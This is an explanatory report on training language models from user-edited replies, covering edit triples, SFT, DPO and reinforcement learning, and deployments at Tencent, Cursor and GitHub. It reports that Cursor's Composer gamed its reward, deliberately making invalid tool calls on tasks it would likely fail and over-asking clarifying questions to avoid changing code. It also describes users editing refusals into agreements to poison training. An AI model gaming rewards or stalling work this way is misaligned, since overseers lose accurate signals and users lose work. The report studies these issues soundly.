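# User-edited model replies as training data: effects on model behavior, safety and attribution

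## What is a user-edited reply, and how can it become training data?

A user-edited reply, or edited reply for short, is a message from an AI model that a user has rewritten in whole or in part. Several AI products let users do this in the window where the reply appears. If the company that makes the product keeps the edited text, it can later use that text to train a model, and one user's wording may then affect how the model answers everyone else.

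Take an ordinary case. Sam asks a chatbot for an email to a manager, gets a stiff draft with the wrong time in it, and fixes it by hand before sending. A record of what happened has three parts:

- The prompt, x: "Write an email to my manager Priya asking to move Thursday's budget meeting because I have a dentist appointment. Sign it Sam."
- The model's original reply, y: "Dear Priya, I hope you are well. I am writing to ask whether we could reschedule Thursday's budget meeting at 2 p.m., as I have a dentist appointment at that time. I apologize for any inconvenience. Kind regards, Sam"
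- The edited reply, y': "Hi Priya, could we move Thursday's 3 p.m. budget meeting to Friday? I have a dentist appointment. Thanks, Sam"

This record is an edit triple. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) base their theory of learning from edits on it in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*. Their x can include more than the typed request, such as the document already on the screen or the user's calendar. If the user sends the draft unchanged, y' equals y, which they call an empty edit.

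The edit cost measures how much the user changed the reply. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of tokens (words or pieces of words) that turn y into y'. Sam's edit cost is high because the edit shortened the reply from 39 words to 19.

Sam's edit combines several kinds of change. Sam loosened the greeting and cut the apology as a matter of taste. The prompt gave no time, so the model made up 2 p.m., and Sam corrected it to the real time. Sam also added "Friday", which the model had no way to guess. The triple contains the original and edited replies but not the reasons for the changes.

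### Other ways of responding to a draft

Sam could have edited the prompt instead, adding "keep it short, the meeting is at 3." That would have changed x, and the model would have generated every word of the new y.

From a thumbs-down, the company would have learned that the draft was poor, but not what a good one looks like. Lambert's (2025) textbook on training models from human judgments, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes such votes as one of the most common ways to collect feedback from live products, along with screens where users pick between two replies. Regenerating the reply is an even vaguer signal, because Sam might dislike the draft or just be curious about what else the model would write.

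Instead of editing a reply, a user can complain about it in a follow-up message. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) gives "Make it shorter" and "X is not right" as examples of follow-up messages, as opposed to new requests. A complaint can contain the reason for the change, which an edit lacks, but the model does the rewriting. ChatGPT offers both options. According to OpenAI's *Working with writing blocks and code blocks in ChatGPT*, a user can type directly into an email draft, or can select a sentence, choose "Ask for changes" and describe what should be different.

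Of these, only a direct edit replaces the model's reply with a finished one in the user's own words. It gives the developer a free example of the desired answer, but someone outside the company wrote that example for their own purposes.

### Some terms from model training

A language model is a program that predicts which token comes next in a text. It writes a reply by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text, until it produces a marker that ends the reply. Its predictions depend on numbers called weights, often billions of them. Training compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights to make that token more likely.

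Developers first do this on enormous amounts of general text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen collection. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the collection consists of prompts with example replies, and training makes the model more likely to give similar replies. Lambert notes that developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the calculation so the model learns to answer users rather than imitate them. SFT on Sam's triple would use x and y' and discard y.

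A preference pair keeps both replies and marks one as better. An edit supplies such a pair automatically, with y' as the better reply and y as the worse. Normally the model writes both replies and a person only judges them, but here the user has written part or all of the better one. Misra and colleagues find that this difference matters for both the theory and the results. As Lambert points out, the preferred reply only has to be better than the other, and both can be wrong. If Sam had shortened the email but missed the wrong time, the two versions would still count as a preference pair.

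With enough pairs, a developer can train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a score, which is higher for the kind of reply people preferred. The developer then trains the language model to write replies that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and uses the pairs directly to make the better reply more probable relative to the worse one. Both methods commonly use a reference model, a saved copy of the language model from before the update. Training penalizes the new model for drifting far from this copy, which limits how much a batch of preferences can overwrite its earlier behavior.

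### The conversation and the weights

Sam's edit can have an effect immediately, even if no company ever trains on it. A chat model usually retains nothing between messages. Each time the user writes, the application resends the whole conversation, with each passage labeled "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for the person, or "assistant" for the model. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes this as the default and adds that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude." Developers can write them, so the label gives a passage's role in the conversation but doesn't identify who wrote it.

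So if the application replaces the draft with Sam's version, the model reads that version as its own earlier text. If Sam then asks for a similar note to the finance team, it will probably be short, start with "Hi" and mention 3 p.m. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT saves edits with the conversation and can use the latest ones when it answers a follow-up question. *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) describes an "Edit History" mode, where a user can have every earlier message rewritten in Spanish or in a more formal style, then continue from the altered conversation.

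Anthropic restricts a related practice called prefilling, in which a developer ends the input with a partial assistant message for the model to continue. Claude 4.5 and earlier models accept prefills, but later models return an error. The later models still accept developer-written assistant messages earlier in the conversation, which is where an edited reply would usually be once the user has written again.

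None of this changes the model's weights. Another person who types Sam's prompt the next day still gets the stiff draft, with whatever time the model makes up. The weights change only if the company adds the edited reply to a training set and trains the model on it. The change then affects everyone who uses the shared model (one set of weights that serves all users). Sam can undo the edit's effect on the chat by restoring the old draft, but that would not reverse a change to the weights.

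A company could also train a model on edited replies unintentionally. Lambert describes two common ways to train on long conversations. The model learns either from only the last assistant message, with everything before it as context, or from every assistant message. If a company trains on every assistant message and its saved conversations contain Sam's text under the assistant label, the model would learn Sam's text as an example of a model reply. To prevent this, the company would have to record that the user had changed the reply. Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* describes a similar mark at the chatbot service Character.AI, which attaches an "edited" label to replies its users rewrite.

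### From the interface to the training set

To turn edited replies into training data deliberately, developers let users edit replies in the interface, log and filter the edits, add those that pass the filter to a training set, and use it to update the model. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) documents each of these steps for CodeBuddy, a coding assistant used daily by more than 10,000 people in the cloud division of the Chinese company Tencent.

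CodeBuddy suggests code at the cursor, and the programmer accepts it, alters it or types something else. As the programmer keeps working, the tool sends new requests that include the surrounding code, so the system can track what happened to each suggestion without the programmer having to submit an edit. The system treats the code before and after the original cursor position as two fixed anchors. When the programmer moves to another file or changes the anchors, it takes the code now between them as the final version. This is often too much text, because the programmer may have gone on writing for many lines, so another language model trims it to the part that would have been useful when the suggestion was made.

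Automated checks then remove code with broken syntax, along with passwords and other credentials, malicious patterns and personal data. Next, the team reduces the share of trivial completions such as a closing bracket, very long completions, and text to which a language model assigns very low probability, which is often a block that the programmer pasted in from elsewhere. The main training set had 50,000 examples, less than 2 percent of a single day's traffic at CodeBuddy's rate of about 273 requests per user per day.

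The team used SFT on these examples and put the new model back into the editor. Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent. The team also kept improving the pipeline during that time, so the gain can't be attributed to the edits alone. The training examples pair the surrounding code with the final version but leave out the model's own suggestion, and some of the final versions are code that the programmer wrote from scratch, so the examples are not quite edit triples.

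Edits that add information missing from the model's input, such as Sam's harmless "Friday", are harder to filter out than passwords and broken code. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) studied a product that listens to medical appointments and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician then corrects. Using data from 30,000 appointments, it estimates that more than 45 percent of the edited notes contain at least one change that nothing in the model's input supports. The clinician may well be right, having seen a lab result or talked to a colleague, but a model that learns to produce the same note from the same input learns to make up lab results.

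Their remedy is to split each edit into its smallest separate changes, tag each one, reverse the unsupported ones and train on the rest. Real clinicians' edits are not public, so they tested the remedy on hospital summaries with simulated edits, which a language model produced from summaries clinicians had written. Training on the raw edits brought three models' summaries closer to the clinicians' versions but made them less faithful to the patient's records. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten hospital stays and found the original model's better supported than the retrained model's in eight. When the unsupported changes were reversed before training, the retrained model did at least as well as the original in nine.

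The method can restore the model's errors, because reversing a substitution brings back the draft's wording. If a filter classified "3 p.m." in Sam's email as unsupported, it would put back "2 p.m.," which the model had made up. A stricter filter in the same work also removes changes that reflect personal style, which would leave little of Sam's edit.

A company can stop an edit at any point on this route. It may keep the edit in the chat. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* excludes Temporary Chats from training, and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* does the same for Incognito chats. The company may also let users opt out, or exclude paying businesses, as GitHub does for its coding assistant Copilot, though it lists "Outputs accepted or modified by you" among the data it may train on. Or it may use feedback only to compare models, not to train them.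 OpenAI says that when a user who has opted out votes on a reply, the entire conversation may still be used for training, which could presumably include an edited reply elsewhere in it.

A company can also use a person's edits to adapt replies for that person alone. Gao and colleagues do this without changing the model's weights. They argue that fine-tuning a model for each of millions of users would cost too much and could void the safety tests that the model passed before release. Instead, after a substantial edit, their system asks a language model to describe what the user seems to want, such as "informal, conversational, short, no closing," and stores the description with the context. For a similar task later, it retrieves the descriptions from the most similar past contexts, merges them and adds the result to the prompt. In tests with users simulated by GPT-4, this led to less total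 editing than several other methods.

### Who edits, and why

Misra and colleagues argue that user edits should be of reasonable quality, because people who need the text want to get it right. This is a fair argument, but users only need the edit to work for the email or patient's note in front of them. Sam has no reason to care whether the edit would make a good lesson for a model, and will stop as soon as the email is good enough. Dong and colleagues raise the same concern about code, where the version a programmer leaves behind may be a quick hack.

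A paid annotator has no use for the email and works from the company's written instructions. Annotators are often hired through an outside vendor that delivers the data in weekly batches, and the company can discard a batch that isn't good enough. Lambert describes this arrangement for people who compare replies, and it would work much the same for people who edit them. The resulting data is closer to the company's own idea of a good reply, provided the annotators follow the instructions and not their own tastes, which Lambert treats as an open question.

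Someone set on misuse may edit a reply in ways the company wouldn't consider an improvement. They might change a refusal into an agreement, so that the model continues as if it had already agreed. If the company trains on edits, they might also submit many of them to change how later models behave. Annotators work under contract and submit their work through a separate channel, but a malicious edit enters through the same text box as Sam's and goes into the same log.

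## How is an edit turned into a change in the model?

A developer can use an edit triple as an example to imitate in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a preference pair in direct preference optimization (DPO), or a penalty to reduce in reinforcement learning. Misra and colleagues analyze all three together, which shows how much the choice of method matters when the data stays the same.

Each method works with the probability that a model writes a particular reply. Let π(y|x) stand for the probability that a model π, given the prompt x, writes the reply y. A model writes one token at a time, so this is the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

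$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{k}\log \pi(y_k\mid x,\,y_{<k})$$

Here y_k is the k-th token of the reply and y_{<k} is everything before it. Log-probabilities are never positive, and a reply with a log-probability of −20 is far more likely than one at −60.

### Imitating the edited reply

In SFT, the developer looks for the weights that make this average as high as possible:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \pi(y'_i\mid x_i)$$

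There are n triples, indexed by i. Each update makes the tokens of the edited reply a little more likely to follow the tokens before them. The original reply y does not appear in the formula, so the update would have been identical if Sam had ignored the draft and typed the short email from scratch.

SFT also gives the words a user changed the same weight as the words the user left alone. Suppose Sam had corrected only the time in the draft, from 2 p.m. to 3 p.m. The edited reply would contain 38 words from the model and one from Sam. Most of the update would reinforce phrases like "I hope you are well," which Sam had not bothered to delete.

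The formula also doesn't separate better writing from new facts. This is why, in the experiment by Jeong and colleagues, SFT on raw edits made hospital summaries less faithful to the records. One model's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5.

### Preferring the edited reply to the draft

If users stop editing before a reply is as good as it could be, SFT trains the model to imitate that partly improved reply. The edited reply y' can still be better than the original y, so Misra and colleagues also consider DPO, which trains on the comparison between the two.

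Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the method. For an edit triple, the loss (the number that training lowers) is:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The fractions compare the model in training, π, with the reference model, π_ref. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The developer chooses β, a positive number. The expression inside σ is the margin, which is positive when training has raised the probability of y' relative to y.

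Suppose, as a made-up example, that β = 0.1 and the reference model gives its own draft a log-probability of −20 and Sam's version −60, because Sam's version contains words that are unlikely under the model. Training starts from a copy of the reference model, so at first both fractions equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the margin is 0. Since σ(0) is 0.5, the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.693.

An update then changes the weights in the direction that raises log π(y'|x) and lowers log π(y|x). Rafailov and colleagues show that this change is scaled by β times σ(−margin), which is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 at the start. Suppose that after a number of updates the log probability of Sam's version has risen to −57 and that of the draft has fallen to −27. The gap between them has risen by 10, from −40 to −30, so the margin is 0.1 × 10 = 1, σ(1) is 0.731, and the loss is 0.313. The scaling factor has fallen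 to about 0.027 because the model has already learned part of this preference. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this scaling, models could degenerate.

The draft is still e^30 times as likely as Sam's version. DPO measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, so a low loss doesn't mean the model would now write Sam's email. With a smaller β, the gap would have to grow more to reach the same margin, which lets the model drift further from that starting point.

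### Where the two replies agree

An edited reply usually shares text with the draft, and DPO handles some of that text differently from SFT. If y and y' begin with the same m tokens, the first m terms of their log-probabilities are identical. They disappear when one is subtracted from the other:

$$\log \pi(y'\mid x)-\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{k>m}\log \pi(y'_k\mid x,y'_{<k})-\sum_{k>m}\log \pi(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})$$

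The same terms cancel for the reference model, so text before the first edited word has no effect on the loss. In the version where Sam corrects only the time, the first 20 words cancel and the comparison begins with "3" against "2." The words after the time are the same in both replies but don't cancel exactly, because the model predicts them after a different number. In the edit Sam actually made, nothing cancels, because Sam changed the first word from "Dear" to "Hi."

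For the time-only edit, SFT would train the model on the whole email, while DPO would focus on the changed digit. The prompt never gave a time, so DPO would wrongly teach the model to favor one made-up time over another. A better draft would have left the time out or asked for it, but neither draft in the pair does this.

The cancellation doesn't prevent the shared words from changing either. The same weights predict every token, so an update meant to change the digit can also change the greeting.

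A more serious problem arises when the two replies are alike. DPO rewards only the gap between them, and the gap can grow while both become less likely. In the worked example, if Sam's version had fallen from −60 to −65 and the draft from −20 to −35, the gap would still have grown by 10 and the loss would still be 0.313, but the model would be about 150 times less likely to write Sam's version.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and show that it occurs even with one prompt and one-word answers. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never." The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained. In another experiment, they trained a model to prefer some refusals over others, and displacement made it refuse less often.

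The paper's explanation is that the model represents the two replies internally in similar ways, so lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other. A score based on this similarity picks out the pairs most likely to cause trouble. Counting shared words did not pick them out nearly as well, so a small edit isn't necessarily dangerous. Still, edits produce many pairs that say almost the same thing, so a developer who plans to use DPO on them should check whether the probability of y' is going up.

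### Treating the edit as a cost

Reinforcement learning needs only the edit cost, a single number per triple. The developer first trains a cost model on the logged drafts to predict how much users would change a reply. The language model then writes new replies, the cost model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights to lower the predicted cost.

Let c(x, y) be the expected edit cost, meaning the average amount that users would change the reply y to the prompt x. Misra and colleagues set the goal of minimizing:

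$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The symbol E stands for an average over prompts and over the replies that π writes to them. The second term is a penalty for departing from the reference model, and β sets how heavy the penalty is. The best possible policy (a policy here is simply a rule for choosing replies, such as a trained model) has an exact formula:

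$$\pi_\star(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-c(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{\tilde y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tilde y\mid x)\,e^{-c(x,\tilde y)/\beta}$$

The formula reduces the reference model's probability for each reply according to how much editing that reply would need. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of these reduced values over all possible replies, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

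Suppose the reference model can write only two emails. It writes a stiff one 90 percent of the time, with an expected cost of 0.8, and a short one 10 percent of the time, with an expected cost of 0.2. The best policy writes the short email 27 percent of the time with β = 0.5 and 98 percent of the time with β = 0.1. The users are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the developer's choice of β.

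Apart from β, the formula depends only on how likely the reference model is to give each reply and how much users edit it. Deleting twenty words of flattery therefore counts the same as deleting a twenty-word safety warning. If people rewrite refusals more heavily than other replies, training makes refusals less likely, and only the formula's reference-model term limits the drop.

DPO comes from the same formula. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to express a reply's reward (here, the negative of its cost) in terms of the two models' probabilities. The total Z(x) is the same for both replies to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. This lets a developer aim for the same best policy without training a cost model, as long as people's preferences follow a certain pattern.

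### What the theory assumes about users

That pattern is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one reply to another depends only on the difference between the replies' rewards. Researchers commonly assume that it describes annotators who choose between two finished replies. An editor revises a reply instead, so Misra and colleagues need an assumption about editing that produces the same model.

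They call it the balance equation. Let q(y'|x, y) be the probability that a user who receives y turns it into y'. For every prompt and every two replies, they assume:

$$\frac{q(y'\mid x,y)}{q(y\mid x,y')}=\frac{\pi_\star(y'\mid x)}{\pi_\star(y\mid x)}$$

If the best policy writes the short email nine times as often as the stiff one, then users who get the stiff email must turn it into the short one nine times as often as users make the opposite change. Now suppose a log contains both emails as a pair. Either the model wrote the stiff one and a user shortened it, or the reverse. Working out the chance of each, and using the formula for the best policy, the reference model's probabilities cancel and the chance that y' is the edited version comes to:

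$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{c(x,y)-c(x,y')}{\beta}\right)$$

This has the Bradley–Terry form, which justifies using DPO on edits. The paper's printed result omits the division by β, so it is exact only when β is 1.

The balance equation makes strong assumptions about how people edit. The best policy depends on the reference model and on β, so the equation ties users' editing habits to the company's old model and to a setting they don't know about. It also requires edits in both directions. People fix spelling mistakes but rarely introduce them. If they never introduced them, the equation would require the best policy never to misspell anything, but the formula for that policy gives some probability to every reply the reference model might write, including those with mistakes.

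The second assumption is that one edit has at least a probability γ of producing the ideal reply, whatever draft the user starts from. A larger γ means a more thorough editor. Together, the two assumptions imply that each round of editing brings the replies closer to the best policy.

Each of the three theorems gives an amount of data sufficient to bring a trained model's J within a target distance ε of the best policy's. In all three, halving ε takes about four times as many triples, but the obstacles differ by method.

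For SFT, the gap can be as large as ε plus a remainder that more data does not remove. The remainder is at most proportional to (1 − γ) × D, where D measures how far the reference model is from the best policy, on a scale from 0 to 1. If D is 0.6, this product is 0.12 for an editor with γ = 0.8 and 0.54 for an editor with γ = 0.1. The remainder arises because SFT teaches the model to write what users produce after one edit. If one edit rarely makes a reply as good as it could be, even a model that imitates the edited replies perfectly will fall short of the best policy.

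DPO has no such remainder, so unfinished edits do less harm. The amount of data it needs depends instead on how well the logged pairs cover the differences between the models that training might produce. That amount also grows as 1/β² and rises steeply if the model is free to move far from the reference. This theorem relies on the balance equation.

The reinforcement learning theorem holds without the balance equation, but it needs a simple relationship between replies and their costs. It also needs a reference model that already writes good replies reasonably often, since otherwise the log contains few costs for them. Finally, the theorem assumes that training assigns each reply the highest cost predicted by any of the cost models that fit the log about equally well, so that the language model can't exploit a reply whose cost was underestimated by chance. Computing this maximum is generally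 impractical.

Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT suits thorough editors, DPO suits logs with good coverage, and reinforcement learning suits cases where neither condition holds but edit costs are easy to predict. These conclusions rest on guarantees about how much data is enough, and a method may need much less in practice. Comparing the guarantees therefore suggests which method to try first but doesn't prove that it will perform best.

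### An experiment with simulated editors

Misra and colleagues tested SFT and DPO but not reinforcement learning, which they found too difficult to implement. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a fairly small open model from Meta. It wrote summaries and emails based on source documents, and a larger model, Qwen 3 32B, played the user.

The simulated user had a hidden list of preferences for each type of document, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief." A "strong" editor applied the whole list, and a "weak" editor applied only some of it each time. The researchers collected 20,000 triples for summaries and 10,000 for emails from each kind of editor. They tested each trained model on 200 new documents, always with the strong editor, and repeated the test three times.

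The table gives the number of word changes divided by the number of words in the model's reply, averaged over replies. Lower is better, and the value can exceed 1 because added words count as changes. The column headings identify the editor who supplied the training data.

| Method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
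| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Early ensemble | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Late ensemble | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

SFT behaves much as the theory predicts. Training on thorough edits reduces the editing that summaries need by almost half, while training on partial edits barely helps. DPO is less consistent. It does well on emails with either kind of edit, but after training on thorough edits to summaries, the model's summaries need more editing than they did before any training.

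That failure also appeared when another model, Llama 3.3 70B, played the user in the test. The cost was 0.97 after DPO and 0.85 without training. With Llama as the user, DPO also lost its advantage over SFT on the weak editor's summaries (0.78 for DPO and 0.77 for SFT), so the evidence that DPO works better with partial edits comes mainly from the emails.

The researchers don't explain why DPO failed on those summaries, but they report that models trained with DPO or the early ensemble tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, even after a search over training settings. To reduce this problem, they cut off replies from every method once the text began to repeat, so the DPO figures in the table already include this partial fix.

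The early ensemble trains one model on the sum of the DPO and SFT losses, with a weight λ. This is a sensible response to likelihood displacement because the SFT loss directly trains the model to make y' more likely. Razin and colleagues show mathematically how adding the SFT loss helps, though in their experiment with refusals, removing the pairs with the most similar replies worked better.

The late ensemble keeps the SFT, DPO and early-ensemble models separate and learns which to use during the test. In round t, it picks the model with the lowest value of:

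$$\frac{C}{N}-\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}}$$

C is the model's total edit cost so far, N is how often the system has used the model, and α controls how much the system explores. The subtracted term favors models that the system has rarely used. This method needs no further training, but some users get replies from worse models while the system identifies them.

Misra and colleagues favor the late ensemble because it has the smallest worst-case gap from the best method, at 0.159. The early ensemble's gap is only slightly larger, at 0.161, and its cost is lower than the late ensemble's in three of the four columns. On the strong editor's emails, the late ensemble does no better than SFT, the worst of the three models it chooses from.

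Edit cost is the only outcome in these results. For summaries, it fell from 0.95 to 0.21, a large gain in matching the simulated user's taste. The researchers did not measure safety, so the results don't show whether the trained models refused harmful requests as often as before or made up more facts.

### Learning a description of the user

PRELUDE, a framework from Gao and colleagues, adds a written description of the user's preferences to later prompts. This brings some of the same benefit without changing the model's weights. The user can also read and correct the description, which nobody can do with a change to billions of weights.

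Across 200 summaries, a simulated user made 48,269 token changes when the system learned nothing and 32,974 when it used the descriptions. For emails, the number fell from 31,103 to 8,391, a drop of 73 percent. When the researchers gave the model the user's true preferences, the totals were 6,573 for summaries and 1,851 for emails, so the system still had much to learn, especially for summaries.

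The description has to fit the kind of document. A version that used one description for every kind led to more editing of summaries than no learning did. Editing could be low even when the description was often inaccurate. In the version with the fewest email edits, the description was closest to the correct hidden preference only 36 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Gao and colleagues did not test whether adding descriptions made the model's replies less safe.

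Both this experiment and Misra's depend on a language model editing text as a person would. Gröner and Chiou (2026) tested this assumption with a simplified version of the setup in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*. GPT-4o and 30 people revised summaries for particular audiences, while the system tried to learn from the revisions.

People's revisions for children averaged 88 tokens, compared with 157 for GPT-4o's. In the simulation, both learning methods beat the system without learning after a single revision. Among the people, only one method led to a significant improvement between the first summary and the last, and the eight participants who used it seemed mostly to be deleting sentences. People's ratings of a draft also correlated only weakly (−0.32) with how much they then changed it. The sample is small, but it gives good reason to doubt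 that the exact savings in the simulated experiments would hold for real users.

### Marking the parts that need work

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) collected the reasons that an edit triple leaves out. They paid annotators to highlight the passages they liked or disliked in a model's reply and to tick reasons such as "It's too wordy." The model then rewrote the reply, fixing one disliked passage at a time from left to right. Each fix produced a preference pair, with the version after the fix as the better reply. The 277 replies yielded 1,303 pairs.

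This avoids some of the problems with edits like Sam's. The model writes both the original reply and the improved one, so the new wording is more likely to be something it can produce, and the annotator's reason is recorded. But the model can misunderstand the complaint or introduce a new mistake while fixing the old one, and no person wrote the final text.

People then compared replies from the models, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. The untrained model, again Llama 3.1 8B, scored 1383. After SFT on the fully revised replies it scored 1377, so imitation alone did not improve the model. Training on ordinary comparisons between two separate replies raised the score to 1465, training on pairs of original and fully revised replies raised it to 1612, and training on the step-by-step pairs raised it to 1634. The difference between the last two scores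 is too small to be reliable. Highlighting added little work, as annotators took 455 seconds per pair of replies with it and 419 without.

The best results came from APO-down, a method related to DPO. CH-Wang and colleagues compared four training methods on separate validation data for each kind of pair. APO-down did best for every kind of revision pair, while DPO did best for ordinary comparisons. Training on the step-by-step pairs with DPO could fail completely. The researchers suggest that revisions may not fit the usual assumption behind preference training. An intermediate version can be worse than the one before it, for instance when half the reply is in the new style and half in the old, but the training data would still mark it as better.

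## Which companies train on edits, and what have they reported?

Tencent has given the clearest account of training on users' edits. Its CodeBuddy model learns from the code that programmers end up with. The coding assistants Cursor and GitHub Copilot rely on signals close to edits, such as whether a programmer accepts a suggestion and how much of it they keep. Meta has trained models on replies that paid annotators rewrote. OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations but doesn't specify in its description of the data what happens to replies that users have edited.

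### Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI models. SpaceX renamed it Grok Build in December 2026 (Smith, *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, 2026). One of its models, Tab, suggests the next change as the programmer types, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how the company trains Tab on users' decisions to accept or reject its suggestions. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, which gives the company many decisions to train on.

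The method is reinforcement learning. In the post's simplified example, the model earns 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it and 0 when it shows nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is:

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40 percent chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10 percent chance has an average reward of -0.15. The model therefore gets the highest average reward by making no suggestion when the chance is below 25 percent. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and other factors.

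Accepting or rejecting a suggestion carries much less information than editing it. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a small version of Cursor's approach, built by the developers of RLinf, an open-source reinforcement learning library. Their tool logs a rejection if the programmer makes other edits or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, so it treats a programmer who types almost the same line by hand the same as one who wanted something completely different. It also counts a programmer as satisfied if they accept the line and then fix a bug in it. Cursor's post doesn't explain how the company treats these cases.

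The update formula works only on suggestions from the version in training, so Cursor has to release each new version to get data for the next. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. For the same number of requests, users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The gain came almost entirely from showing fewer unwanted suggestions, which helps programmers concentrate but is weak evidence that the suggestions themselves got better.

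Cursor later used a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out larger tasks by reading files, running commands and changing code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from interactions with users, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the weights and releases the new version if it passes automated tests. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one, Composer's code changes stayed in users' projects 2.28 percent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

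The first of those measures is the closest Cursor comes to measuring edit cost. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe a related measure, Keep Rate, which is the share of the model's code that remains after fixed periods of time. It falls when users rewrite the code by hand or ask the model to fix it. Heule and Katz use it to compare versions of the software around the model, and they don't describe it as a training reward. The Composer post doesn't give the full reward.

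Cursor describes two cases of reward hacking, in which a model gets a better reward without doing what its developers wanted. In one, Cursor at first discarded examples where Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command. Composer learned to make invalid requests deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by scoring those examples as failures.

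In the other case, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when a change looked risky, because it faced no penalty for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop, and the rate of code changes would have kept falling if Cursor hadn't noticed the drop and changed the reward. Tab's developers intended it to have a similar incentive to do nothing when unsure, but in Composer that incentive became a fault.

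Cursor's data terms would allow it to train on edits directly. According to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company may train on prompts, code and "editor actions" when a user turns off Privacy Mode. The term "editor actions" is broad enough to include every correction a programmer makes.

### GitHub Copilot

GitHub originally tuned Copilot to maximize its acceptance rate, then found that this could favor lots of short, simple suggestions. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a newer model that the company also optimized for "accepted and retained characters", the amount of suggested text that stays in the final code. That amount rose by 20 percent, and the acceptance rate rose by 12 percent.

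GitHub trained this model with rewards for quality, relevance and helpfulness. The company doesn't say that any of those rewards came from users' edits, so retention may only have helped it decide which model to release. An early version padded its suggestions with comments because the training favored longer suggestions, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

GitHub did train on edits for another Copilot feature, which predicts the programmer's next change. It first used pull requests, the finished changes that programmers submit for review, but the model was too cautious and often did nothing. Pull requests leave out half-finished and abandoned changes, and they rarely show when code should be left alone. GitHub then recorded editing sessions from volunteers inside the company and used SFT on those, which worked much better. A small, carefully chosen set worked better than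 a larger one. These sessions cover more than edited replies, since programmers mostly change code for reasons unrelated to a model's suggestion.

GitHub later added reinforcement learning, using a large reasoning model to judge the suggestions. The table compares three releases with the version in use at the time. The last column multiplies the changes in the first two, assuming the acceptance rate is a share of the suggestions shown.

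| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Rate of hiding suggestions | Implied change in accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

The April model seems to have been more useful, since people accepted more of its work. The later two models, like Cursor's Tab update, made fewer suggestions, and their acceptance rates rose mainly because people had fewer to reject.

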